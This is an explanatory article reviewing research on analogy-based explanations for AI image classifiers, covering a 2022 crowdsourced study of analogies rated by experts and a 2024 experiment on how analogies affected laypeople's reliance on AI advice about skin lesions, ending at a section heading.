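# Explaining AI image classification with everyday analogies: the work of Gaole He, Ujwal Gadiraju and colleagues

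## Why add everyday analogies to an AI explanation

Analogy-based explanation is a technique in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the predictions of machine-learning models understandable to people. He, Balayn and colleagues proposed it in *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (2022) for laypeople, who often cannot follow the explanations that specialists use. They designed it for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "high-calorie food" or "cancer". The user sees the category, then a sentence naming the evidence for it in the picture, then an everyday comparison that shows how strong that evidence is.

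Gaole He, the first author, was a doctoral candidate at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Ujwal Gadiraju, the last author, co-supervised the doctorate, which Gaole He finished with *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). The other authors were Agathe Balayn, Jie Yang and Stefan Buijsman. Buijsman worked in Delft's ethics and philosophy of technology group, and the other four worked in its Web Information Systems group. TU Delft lists all five as winners of the Best Paper Award at the 2022 AAAI Conference on Human Computation and Crowdsourcing, where the paper appeared. The paper covered writing analogies and rating their quality. The same authors later tested analogies on users, and *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (2024) reported that the analogies did not help people make better use of the AI's advice.

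### From pixels to concepts

A common way to explain a prediction is feature attribution, which marks the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, that most influenced the model. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) describes how two prominent methods, LIME and SHAP, treat the model as a black box, query it many times, and use the outputs to build a simple approximation that holds only for inputs close to the one being explained. For a picture, the user typically gets a heat map. An engineer may recognise from the map that the model relied on the background, but a layperson has to guess what about the coloured patches mattered.

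Been Kim and colleagues offered an alternative in 2018 with concept activation vectors, which describe a network's behaviour through concepts that people choose. To study the concept "striped", researchers feed the network striped pictures and random ones, record the activity of one inner layer, and fit a linear boundary between the two sets. The vector for "striped" is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For each zebra picture, the researchers then compute whether moving the layer's activity slightly along that vector raises the network's score for "zebra". The share of pictures for which it does measures how much stripes matter to the label.

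A concept-level explanation names human-recognisable concepts that a prediction rests on. According to He and colleagues, laypeople understand these better than highlighted features, but only if they know the concept. "Chocolate" as a reason for "high-calorie food" needs no explanation. In medical diagnosis, the concept may be a chemical or an arrangement of cells, and its name helps a patient little more than a heat map would. He and colleagues also had a legal motive for addressing this problem. They read European data-protection law as giving users a right to meaningful explanations, and they expected the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, to require transparency from many systems.

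### The glands and the unicorn

The paper's leading example is a needle core biopsy, a thin cylinder of tissue taken from the prostate. The model classifies an image of the tissue as positive for cancer, and the concept-level explanation gives "cribriform and fused glands" as the reason. Cribriform means pierced with holes, like a sieve. Most patients would not know the term, or whether such glands confirm cancer or only suggest it.

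Gaole He and colleagues call this explanation the target sentence, the one the analogy has to clarify. In their analogy-based explanation, they first reword it to state how strongly the concept indicates the label, so these glands are "definitely a sign of prostate cancer". They then add the analogy, "It is like recognizing a unicorn due to the horn on its head." The reader knows that a single horn is enough to identify a unicorn, and infers that the glands are enough to identify the cancer.

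The comparison conveys only how strong the evidence is. It doesn't explain what cribriform glands are or why a tumour would produce them, and it doesn't help the user check whether the image contains them or whether the model has diagnosed this patient correctly. The unicorn comparison would work just as well if a nonsense word replaced "cribriform and fused glands". The authors see this as a merit, since the user can act on the explanation without understanding the pathology.

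The paper does not discuss a weak point in this example. The original concept-level explanation reports the glands and the diagnosis, but somebody has to add the word "definitely". That word could describe how reliably these glands indicate cancer or how heavily the classifier weighs them. The two roughly agree for a good model. They differ for a model that has learned a spurious pattern, which is when a user most needs to know which one the sentence describes. The horn also slightly overstates how strongly the glands indicate cancer, because a horn is part of the definition of a unicorn, whereas a gland pattern is evidence that can mislead.

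### What makes an analogy work

In a typical analogy, according to Gentner and Smith's *Analogical Learning and Reasoning* (2013), a familiar and concrete domain serves as a model for understanding a less familiar one. Cognitive psychologists call the familiar one the source domain and the less familiar one the target domain. In the biopsy example, the target is medical diagnosis, and the authors describe the source as fantasy.

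Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory treats an analogy as an alignment between two domains, a source and a target. He and colleagues take three conditions from that tradition. Each element in the source should correspond to exactly one element in the target. The domains should share relations, whether or not their elements look alike. Those relations should also be connected in a system, because connected relations let a reader draw new inferences.

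Gentner and Forbus (2025) give an example that meets all of these. When the US Supreme Court struck down parts of the Voting Rights Act in 2013, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. The act corresponds to the umbrella and discriminatory voting rules to the rain. The umbrella keeps you dry, being dry makes the umbrella look unnecessary, and throwing it away exposes you to the rain again. This causal chain gives listeners a reason to think the decision was a mistake. The unicorn analogy also has one-to-one correspondence (horn to glands, unicorn to cancer) and a shared relation, "is a sure sign of". But that relation is not part of a chain, so the reader can infer only how sure the sign is.

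The authors also draw on Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard, who proposed in 1989 that three factors together shape which analogy people settle on: similarity in meaning, correspondence in structure, and the purpose the analogy serves. Glands and horns are barely similar in meaning, so the biopsy example depends on structure and purpose. Some of the scales experts later used to rate the analogies came from these ideas.

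Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero studied analogies for health risks in 2013 and found that the most helpful ones combined a familiar source with a closely similar relation. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) report in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that these analogies, which took forms such as "as a car alarm is to theft", improved performance on medical problems. People good with numbers improved on the difficult problems, while people poor with numbers improved on the easy ones.

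### Forerunners, and the goal of appropriate reliance

Few researchers had tried using analogies to explain AI predictions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a broad literature review, noted that explanations often take the form of analogies but did not pursue the subject. Gaole He and colleagues name only two predecessors.

Hüllermeier's analogies use no everyday knowledge. They relate four items from the same data set in the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*". For a feature scaled from 0 to 1, the strength of the analogy is 1 − |(*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)| if both differences have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. If *a* and *b* score 0.8 and 0.6 while *c* and *d* score 0.5 and 0.4, the differences are 0.2 and 0.1, so the strength is 0.9. Averaging over all features gives the strength of the whole analogy.

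Hüllermeier illustrates this with 172 mathematics journals in four quality classes, scored on criteria such as citations and number of articles. To explain why one journal landed in class C instead of B, the method finds one A journal and two B journals to compare it with. The A journal relates to one B journal as the other B journal relates to the C journal, and the strength of this analogy is about 0.98. This explanation can show an editor how large the difference between adjacent classes is, which the unicorn comparison cannot do for a patient. It also requires the reader to understand the criteria. Hüllermeier called the evidence anecdotal and left a user study to later work.

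The other forerunner is *Walking on Eggshells*, a 2022 paper by Gaole He and Gadiraju. Its subtitle includes the goal of the later work, to "promote appropriate reliance" on AI. Microsoft (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct AI outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Users over-rely on AI when they follow wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. In the 2023 paper, Gaole He and colleagues say more precisely that a user should follow the system where it is more accurate than the user would be. This is hard because people seldom know how accurate they are on a difficult task, let alone how accurate the system is on the case in front of them.

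By this definition, an explanation improves reliance only if it affects users differently when the AI is right and when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people agree with the AI more often in both cases will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. An analogy could improve reliance by exposing weak evidence. For example, if a model labels a room a bedroom because it contains a chair, an analogy that shows how little a chair proves should make the user hesitate. The unicorn comparison doesn't help in this way because it reads the same whether or not the model has correctly identified the glands.

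### The premises of the argument

The case that He and colleagues make for analogies comes down to three premises:

1. Laypeople need only enough understanding to decide well, and can do without the technical content.
2. Laypeople share a stock of commonsense knowledge about the everyday world.
3. Analogical inference carries that knowledge over to the unfamiliar case, at low mental effort.

What counts as deciding well is partly a question of values, but whether a partial understanding is enough to decide well is an empirical question. To support the first premise, the authors cite airline passengers, who choose to fly without knowing about lift and drag or how an engine works. The comparison is limited because passengers trust aviation as a whole and nobody asks them to spot a faulty engine. A user who receives AI advice on one image after another has to do something similar to spotting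 faults, and may need more of the technical content than a passenger does. The paper also mentions loan applicants, who need to know what they could change to get a different decision. An analogy that conveys how strongly some factor counted against them does not give them this information.

The assumption that people share everyday knowledge is also an empirical claim. The paper borrows a definition of commonsense knowledge as information that humans "typically have" for making sense of everyday situations, which allows for exceptions. The study found some. The experts who rated the analogies disagreed so much, even about how familiar the everyday concepts were, that the paper concludes that commonsense explanations do not suit everyone equally.

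The argument depends most on the last premise, for which the 2022 paper relied on research from outside AI. Teachers have long used analogies to introduce new material, and research on health risks shows that a familiar comparison can improve performance. But the same literature has discouraging results for the people the Delft group wanted to reach. He and colleagues cite a study by Pighin and colleagues in which participants judged risks of 1 in 5,390, 1 in 770 and 1 in 110. Analogies helped participants with good numerical skills tell the three apart, but not those with poor skills, who presumably needed the help most. This older work also doesn't address whether analogies that help people understand a risk would help them catch a classifier's mistake.

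### Faithfulness and persuasion

He and colleagues concede two limits that better-written analogies would not remove. An analogy cannot be more faithful to the model than the concept-level explanation it is based on. If the explanation cites cribriform glands but the classifier responded to a staining artefact, the unicorn comparison repeats the error, and the reader is even less likely to notice it because the comparison draws attention to horns instead of the tissue.

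The other limit is that familiar material may persuade people more readily than technical terms do, so a good analogy could make a misleading explanation more harmful. Research on metaphor gives this worry some support. Gaole He and colleagues report two meta-analyses in which metaphors with familiar sources were more persuasive, the later one in direct comparison with literal messages. They also describe an experiment by Barilli and colleagues that compared risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900 to the odds of drawing a red ball from a jar. The analogy did not help participants distinguish the two risks, but it led them to rate both as less serious, by a full point on a seven-point scale. If an analogy similarly moved people towards an AI system's answer without improving their judgement, the result would be over-reliance. Gaole He later described the danger as an "illusion of explanatory depth",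 the feeling of understanding something better than one does, and counted analogy-based explanations among the methods that may induce it.

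## The 2022 study: analogies written by crowd workers and rated by experts

For the 2022 study, He and colleagues paid 100 people on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific to write 600 analogies, and five experts rated about half of them. Researchers needed a set of analogies and a way to tell good ones from bad before they could test whether analogies inform users or only persuade them.

### How the workers wrote the analogies

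The workers explained labels for two kinds of photograph. In the calorie task, the label was "high calorie" for food with more than 30% fat and "low calorie" for everything else. In the scene task, the label was one of six types of room, such as a bathroom or a conference room. The researchers wanted tasks that ordinary people could interpret and that differed in how explicit the relation between concept and label was. For example, a bed has an obvious relation to a bedroom, while chocolate only tends to go with high calories.

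For each task the authors chose six cases, each pairing a label with one or more concepts visible in the photograph, such as chocolate and ice cream. They judged that the concepts gave positive evidence for the label in two cases, inconclusive evidence in two and negative evidence in two. The workers saw a box around each concept and a label presented as the prediction, but the paper doesn't describe a trained model that made these predictions or a method for extracting the concepts from one. The analogies therefore express people's beliefs about food and furniture, not how a classifier reached its answer.

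Each worker first picked one of six templates, which set how strongly the concept indicated the label. The authors included weak and negative evidence because classifiers sometimes learn spurious patterns, such as recognising a dog by the grass around it. Their own examples all came from the calorie task:

| Evidence | Template | Concept judged against "high calorie" | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
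| Positive | Definite sign of | Mayonnaise | A trunk and an elephant |
| Positive | Typically associated with | Chocolate | Printers and offices, though homes have printers too |
| Inconclusive | Insufficient | Bread | A chair, which could be in a living room or a bedroom |
| Inconclusive | Irrelevant | A plate | A stone, when trying to recognise a continent |
| Negative | Seldom found at | Carrots | Cats and water |
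| Negative | Contradicts with | A vegetable salad | Water and electrical appliances |

Suppose the label is "high calorie" and the box surrounds some carrots. A worker who picks "seldom found at" starts from the target sentence "Carrots are seldom found in high calorie food" and fills in the two blanks in "This is like ___ can seldom be found in ___." If the worker enters "polar bears" and "the savannah", the result is the comparison in the paper's title. The reader knows that polar bears live elsewhere and infers that carrots are strong evidence against the label.

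Workers sometimes disagreed about how strong the evidence was. In three of the paper's sample analogies, they described a fireplace as a definite sign of a bedroom, as insufficient evidence of one, and as something bedrooms seldom have. A working system would have to take the strength of the evidence from the model, because an analogy that conveys the wrong strength misinforms the user even if it is well written.

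Several of the rules came from a pilot with seven people, who each attempted all 12 cases. They ran out of ideas after a few, and some reused the examples from one task as answers in the other. In the main study, each worker therefore did six cases from a single task, for £1.35. A button showed 13 everyday domains to draw on, including weather, sports and electronics. Workers could not use any concept or label that appeared in the task, and they could not submit the same analogy twice. The instructions also ruled out comparisons from the task's own domain, so a worker explaining rooms could not write about furniture.

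### What the experts scored

The authors drew up nine dimensions of quality from the literature on analogy and their own expectations of a good explanation. Four concern how the comparison relates to the target sentence: structural correspondence, relational similarity, transferability and helpfulness. The other five concern the comparison on its own.

The five experts all had at least a basic knowledge of machine learning and explainable AI. They rated 294 analogies, written by 49 of the 100 workers. All five scored the same 29 analogies, and each scored another 53 alone. The total of 82 per expert took about two and a half hours. Experts could skip any analogy that broke the rule about domains. Under this rule, 255 of the 294 analogies (87%) were valid, and the experts produced 358 full ratings.

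| Dimension | What the expert judged | Result | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural correspondence | How well the things in the comparison line up with those in the target sentence | 2.66 | 0.191 | 0.15 |
| Relational similarity | How alike the two relations are | 3.01 | 0.374 | 0.17 |
| Transferability | How well the comparison would work in other contexts | 3.52 | 0.445 | 0.11 |
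| Helpfulness | How far it helps the expert understand the target sentence | 3.23 | – | 0.14 |
| Familiarity | How well the expert knows the everyday concepts | 4.19 | 0.312 | 0.03 |
| Simplicity | Whether other people would find it easy to understand | 4.11 | 0.467 | 0.14 |
| Misunderstanding | Whether it has more than one interpretation | Yes in 53 of 358 | – | 0.35 |
| Syntactic correctness | Whether the sentence is grammatical | Yes in 310 of 358 | – | 0.64 |
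| Factual correctness | Whether it is true of the real world | Yes in 247 of 358 | – | 0.22 |

The first six results are averages on a five-point scale. The workers managed to write simple sentences about familiar things, but they had more trouble matching those things to the concept and label the analogy was meant to explain.

The paper's figure for factual correctness, 79.7%, is too high. In 198 of the 358 ratings, an expert judged the comparison true as written. In another 49, it would have been true with the two filled-in terms swapped. These 247 ratings are 79.7% of the 310 in which the expert found the sentence grammatical, but only 69% of all 358. The authors later write that around a third of the analogies were false, which matches the lower figure.

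The averages in the table also leave out the false comparisons. Under the rating manual, experts had to give any false comparison the lowest helpfulness score. Including those ratings would lower the average helpfulness score from 3.23 to about 2.5, below the middle of the scale.

### Why the experts disagreed

The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

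α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is roughly what would result from shuffling all the scores among the analogies at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more than they would by chance. The researchers merged the five-point scores into negative, neutral and positive, then calculated alpha for the 22 shared analogies that counted as valid. Alpha was 0.14 for helpfulness, so the experts disagreed about 86% as much as shuffled scores would. It was 0.03 for familiarity, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Only grammar, at 0.64, came close to 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

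One shared analogy compared the claim that lemon "is seldom found in high calorie food" to the claim that "having hair is irrelevant for recognising a human". The five experts rated its helpfulness 1, 5, 5, 1 and 2, and its relational similarity 1, 1, 5, 1 and 3. When the authors asked for reasons, an expert who had given mostly 1s admitted not understanding the analogy. The expert who had given 5s throughout reasoned that calories are common to all food, just as hair is common to nearly all humans.

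He and colleagues concluded that people judge an analogy differently because their experience of the world differs. On this view, the disagreement is informative, and designers should adapt analogies to the individual user. The lemon example supports that conclusion poorly. The analogy is faulty because it mixes two templates, with lemon counting against the label and hair counting neither for nor against it. Anyone who applied the definition of relational similarity strictly would score it low, regardless of their experience with lemons.

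A simpler explanation is that the scales were unreliable. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and as signal when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Disagreement about familiarity fits the description of signal, since some people know what Harrods is and others do not. Alpha is also a questionable measure for familiarity, because such measures traditionally assume that each item has one true label, as *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) explains. But structural correspondence and relational similarity are meant to be properties of the analogy, and the experts agreed on them hardly any better than on familiarity.

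Alpha can also make agreement look worse than it is when nearly all the scores are high. Expected disagreement is then small, so a few stray scores can pull alpha towards zero. Noviello, Birillo and Migut (2026), in *ANVIL*, found this effect when 11 educators rated analogies for computer science topics. Alpha never exceeded 0.18, even after the researchers merged the four-point scores into low and high, yet the educators mostly agreed that the analogies were adequate. Their agreement on the two criteria for analogies was 0.77 and 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to lopsided scores. The same effect may explain part of the low alphas for familiarity and simplicity in the 2022 study, where the averages were above 4. It is a weaker explanation for helpfulness and relational similarity, whose scores spread across the whole scale.

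Personalisation would make sense only if the differences between people were stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) shows how researchers can check this by separating item difficulty, rater strictness and consistent patterns of agreement or disagreement between particular people. Strictness alone would be no reason to personalise, because a strict rater marks down every analogy. Researchers can also ask people to rate the same items twice. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts after barely agreeing on how subjective they were. The correlation between their scores rose to 0.678, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. Much of their original disagreement therefore did not reflect a lasting difference in outlook.

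He and colleagues collected each rating once, so their data cannot rule out the same thing. Better procedures might also have increased agreement. In *Teaching Through Analogies*, Barakat and Kochmar (2026) gave seven graduate students definitions and worked examples before they rated 45 analogies, and obtained alphas of 0.34 to 0.38. Agreement was higher, at 0.48, when the students ranked three analogies for the same concept instead of scoring each one. Their study used different analogies and shorter scales, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the scoring method caused some of the experts' disagreement in 2022. Unreliable scales explain that disagreement at least as well as differences in experience do, except perhaps for familiarity.

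### How good the analogies were

He and colleagues concluded that their method produces "high-quality" analogies, and that the dimensions they proposed indicate which ones people will find helpful. They based the second claim on rank correlations, where 1 would mean that two sets of scores put the analogies in the same order. Helpfulness correlated positively with all the other dimensions rated on a five-point scale. The correlation was strongest for simplicity (0.467) and weakest for structural correspondence (0.191), which structure-mapping theory treats as central to a good analogy.

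These correlations are hard to interpret because the same person supplied both scores. If some experts rate generously on every scale and others rate harshly, the scores will correlate positively even if the dimension has no effect on helpfulness. The lemon scores show how this could happen, since one expert gave 5 on all six scales and another gave 1 on four of them. The authors could have avoided the problem by checking whether one expert's score for relational similarity predicted another's score for helpfulness, but they had only 22 valid shared analogies.

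Comparing the two tasks gives another reason to doubt that relational similarity makes analogies more helpful. Analogies about rooms scored significantly higher on relational similarity than analogies about calories (p = 0.006), probably because the relation between furniture and rooms is more explicit. But the researchers found no significant difference in helpfulness, though they could have missed a small one. They reasonably concluded that improving a single dimension may not improve understanding.

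The claim of high quality depends mostly on familiarity and simplicity, and a sentence can be familiar and simple without explaining anything. The sample analogies also give reason to question the high scores for structure. The paper's example of a 5 for structural correspondence compares a medical monitor as a sign of a hospital room to an echocardiogram as a sign of a pulse oximeter. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart, and a pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood. Neither is a sign of the other, and few laypeople would know both terms.

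The experts who gave these scores were "five colleagues in TU Delft", according to *Analogy-based explanation evaluation dataset* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2025). When they rated simplicity, they were guessing what laypeople would understand. They also had little to gain from the analogies, because they didn't need help to understand that carrots are seldom high in calories. The authors acknowledge that an analogy may add effort and confuse people when a task involves only everyday concepts. Both of their tasks were of this kind, so the helpfulness ratings are weak evidence about cases like the prostate biopsy, where the reader does not know the concept.

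The study did not measure users' understanding of a model or their ability to catch its errors, and no participants used the analogies to make decisions. It also had no baseline for judging what the comparisons added, because nobody rated the target sentences without them. Its practical result was a set of analogies, 37 of which the researchers reused in their 2024 experiment.

### Getting machines to write the analogies

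Because workers tired quickly and about a third of their comparisons were false, He and colleagues hoped to automate part of the writing. They proposed using knowledge bases, which store facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "polar bear, found at, Arctic". Given the relation between a concept and its label, software could look up true everyday facts with the same relation and show them to a worker. They also suggested automatic checks for grammar, uncommon concepts and words with several meanings. They repeated these proposals in 2024. Large language models have since made it possible to generate the whole comparison automatically.

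In May 2026 Barakat and Kochmar compared 12 language models that generated analogies for teaching science, such as the solar system for the atom. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the results from 1 to 3. The models' top suggestions averaged 2.46 for coherence (whether the pairing made intuitive sense) but only 1.84 for the soundness of the mapping. The crowd workers' analogies were also easy to follow but did not line up well with the target. When the researchers listed the parts that had to correspond, such as the nucleus and the sun, the average similarity between the models' explanations and human-written ones rose from 0.72 to about 0.85. Barakat and Kochmar chose the models partly for cost and included several small ones, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

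The 2022 templates produce shorter analogies, close to the word analogies that Liu, Marjieh and colleagues studied in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026). Six models and a large group of people completed analogies of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to ___". Other people then rated how similar the two relations were, which is almost the same as rating relational similarity in the 2022 study. They rated the answers of five of the six models above the human ones, by 0.08 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage came mainly from a long tail of weak human answers, and it largely disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answer from each side. For analogy-based explanations, this suggests that a model would mainly help by eliminating bad comparisons, and that the best human ones may be hard to improve on.

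A model can make more mistakes in a longer analogy. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, for 30 analogies explaining concepts from school biology and physics. Only 16 were free of errors. Warning the model about the types of error it had made did not raise the proportion of correct analogies. When it chose the best of three attempts for each concept, six of the ten chosen analogies were correct. All five of the biology analogies it chose were sound, but three of the five in physics were wrong.

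Models can also do some of the checking. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a language model's scores for analogy quality had a correlation of 0.66 with the average scores of 15 people, ranging from 0.50 to 0.81 depending on which model had written the analogies. Barakat and Kochmar found that their automatic judge matched people's rankings better than it matched their absolute scores. Matching the rankings would be enough to pick the best of several candidates, which is most of what He, Gadiraju and colleagues wanted from automatic evaluation in the 2022 study, but it would not establish that the chosen analogy helps anyone.

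Shao and colleagues tested that directly in a school. They gave two groups of students 20 questions on four unfamiliar concepts. One group had only textbook explanations, and the other had the same explanations preceded by analogies from GPT-4o. Among the 44 students whose papers the researchers could use, those with analogies did significantly better in biology but not in physics. They were more confident in both subjects, but confidence did not track accuracy in either group. Two students said in interviews that they read the analogy first and did not go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. One question required knowing which immune cells recognise foreign substances, a detail the analogy left out, and the proportion of correct answers was 27 percentage points lower among the students who had the analogy.

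## The 2024 experiment: analogies in judging skin lesions

In 2024, He and colleagues reported an experiment in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in which laypeople judged whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Skin lesions suited analogies better than the food and furniture in the 2022 study, because few laypeople know whether a "blue-whitish veil" is a bad sign. The researchers preregistered the experiment, fixing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

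### The task and the participants

They recruited 486 people on Prolific and analysed data from 280, after excluding everyone who failed an attention check or left a response blank. They had calculated that they needed 265 to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small one. Of the 280 participants, 166 reported no knowledge or experience of skin cancer. Participants earned £2, plus 10 pence for each correct decision.

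Each participant judged 14 images from HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 (71.4%). The researchers deliberately included a high share of errors, as the system was wrong on only about 9% of the images they chose from. In a pilot, 17 people working without AI got 59.2% right. In the main experiment, only about 51% of first answers were right, so participants had good reason to take the AI's advice.

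### How the system turned an image into evidence

The system was a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, a design introduced by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. A standard concept bottleneck model first predicts which concepts an image contains, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Training one requires images that people have already labelled with concepts. The post-hoc version avoids this by starting from a finished network:

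1. Developers find a concept activation vector for each concept, using a separate set of images with and without it.
2. For each new image, the model computes a concept score, which measures how far the network's internal representation of the image points along that vector.
3. A linear classifier multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results to choose a label.

Restricting the model to concepts lowered its performance only slightly on HAM10000. With only eight concepts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one.

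Because the last step is a sum, each concept makes a separate contribution to the prediction:

contribution = weight × concept score

A positive contribution favours "malignant" and a negative one favours "benign". He and colleagues called a contribution "strong" evidence if its size was at least 0.5 and "moderate" if it was between 0.1 and 0.5, and left out anything smaller. For example, if irregular streaks have a weight of 1.5 and an image without them has a score of −0.4, the contribution is −0.6, so the absence of streaks is strong evidence for "benign". If regular dots have a weight of −0.8 and a score of 0.3, they contribute −0.24, which is moderate evidence for "benign".

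The target sentences made these numbers sound more conclusive than they were. They used "definitely a sign of" for a strong contribution, but if the classifier's total is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, a contribution of 0.5 multiplies the odds by only about 1.65. The sentences also read like general medical facts, although each contribution applies to a single image. Depending on their score, the same streaks could be described as a definite sign of cancer in one image and only typical of it in another.

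### Five versions of the same explanation

The medical names would have given the answers away, because words like "irregular" and "atypical" suggest cancer. The researchers replaced them with "type 1" and "type 2", and the numbers offered no hint: type 1 streaks pointed to "malignant", but type 1 dots and globules pointed to "benign". Everyone outside the control group saw a chart with an example picture of each concept. They then received four to seven explanations per image, in one of four forms:

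| Condition | People | Explanation shown with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 55 | None |
| Concept-level explanation | 55 | "absence of Streaks - type 1: strong evidence" |
| Target sentence | 55 | "Streaks - type 1 is definitely a sign of malignant", so their absence supports "benign" |
| Analogy | 53 | The same text as in the target-sentence condition, then "This is like how a beak is a definite sign of a bird" |
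| Analogy on demand | 62 | The same text as in the target-sentence condition, with a "Clarify" button that revealed the analogy |

The target-sentence condition, which He and colleagues call "Concept-Imp", differs from the analogy condition only in lacking the analogy, so comparing the two isolates the analogy's effect. However, they framed their hypotheses about understanding and reliance as comparisons with conventional concept-level explanations, which mixes the effect of the analogy with that of rewording the evidence as a full sentence.

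The analogies came from the crowd workers in the 2022 study. The researchers kept those that experts had rated above 3 out of 5 for being grammatical, true and simple, then selected 37 by hand. Of these, 11 expressed "definite sign of", 9 "typically associated with", 9 "seldom found at" and 8 "contradicts with". For each explanation, the software drew one at random from those with the matching template. The beak analogy therefore matched the strength of the evidence but had no connection to streaks or skin. Because the 14 images had at least 56 explanations between them and there were only 37 analogies, participants in the analogy condition must have seen some analogies more than once.

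The beak analogy also has a logical problem. It describes what the presence of a beak means, but the reader has to judge what the absence of streaks means, and the second doesn't follow from the first. For example, a duvet is a definite sign of a bed, but a missing duvet doesn't rule out a bed. A missing beak does rule out a bird, but only because all birds have beaks.

### Measuring reliance

When someone agrees with correct advice, they may simply have had the same answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed recording a first answer and counting only the cases in which it differs from the AI's. They defined two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

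RAIR = cases where the user switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases where the user kept their correct answer ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

He and colleagues added a third measure, which Gaole He and two co-authors had used in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

accuracy under initial disagreement = correct final answers in cases of disagreement ÷ all cases of disagreement

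A user who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never switches has the reverse. Someone who switches at random in 60% of disagreements will average a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.4. The two measures add up to more than 1 only if the user switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

Accuracy under initial disagreement can hide this. With only two possible labels, either the user or the AI is right in every disagreement, so the measure is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by how often the AI and the user are right, respectively. The results for individual images imply that the AI was right in about 73% of disagreements. A participant who always switched to the AI's answer would therefore have scored about 0.73, higher than the average in any condition, while catching none of the AI's errors.

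### Results for the four hypotheses

The experiment supported none of its four hypotheses. Gaole He and colleagues expected analogies to improve participants' understanding of the AI system. To test this, they asked participants afterwards which concepts indicated each label, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with a weighted F1 measure, which penalises both wrong choices and omissions. The averages were 0.55 for concept-level explanations, 0.58 for target sentences, 0.56 for analogies and 0.52 for analogies on demand, with no significant difference (p = 0.616). Picking four of the eight concepts at random for each label would score about 0.51 on average, so participants had learned very little in any condition. The test also suited the analogies poorly, because they convey how strong the evidence is rather than which label it supports.

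They also expected analogies to make reliance more appropriate. The table gives the averages for each condition:

| Condition | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy under initial disagreement | Share of disagreements where the user switched | Final agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Concept-level explanation | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
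| Target sentence | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Analogy | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Analogy on demand | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Target sentences alone produced a RAIR of 0.70, against 0.54 when an analogy followed them. Accuracy when participants initially disagreed with the AI was also higher without the analogy (0.65 against 0.51), and both differences were significant. Adding the analogy removed most of the benefit of the target sentence. Target sentences alone also did better than the control and concept-level conditions on both measures. He and colleagues' summary table credits the "Concept" condition with the best reliance, but their results show that it was "Concept-Imp", the target-sentence condition.

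The significant result for RAIR is not very secure. The test across all five conditions gave p = 0.012, just below the researchers' threshold of 0.0125. They used the same threshold to compare pairs of conditions, but five conditions make ten pairs, so a full correction would require a stricter threshold.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.703), and every group scored below the 71.4% it could have reached by always following the AI. This is a common outcome. Fok and Weld reviewed earlier experiments in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) and concluded that explanations rarely help people and AI together outperform the AI alone.

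The researchers hypothesized that analogies would reduce mental load. Participants rated their load on a scale from −7 to 7, and the control group reported significantly less (−2.25) than the four groups with explanations (−1.42 to −0.88). The averages for target sentences and analogies were close, at −0.88 and −1.07.

Participants who could call up analogies only when needed were the slowest, averaging 658 seconds for the 14 images, although the researchers had expected them to decide faster. The control group took 462 seconds, significantly less than every group with explanations. Participants took about as long with analogies (574 seconds) as with target sentences (575 seconds), although reading the 56 or more extra comparisons at a normal pace would take about three minutes, so many probably skimmed or skipped the analogies. The longer text may also have discouraged them from reading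 the target sentences, which would help explain the lower RAIR.

### Did the analogies help people catch errors?

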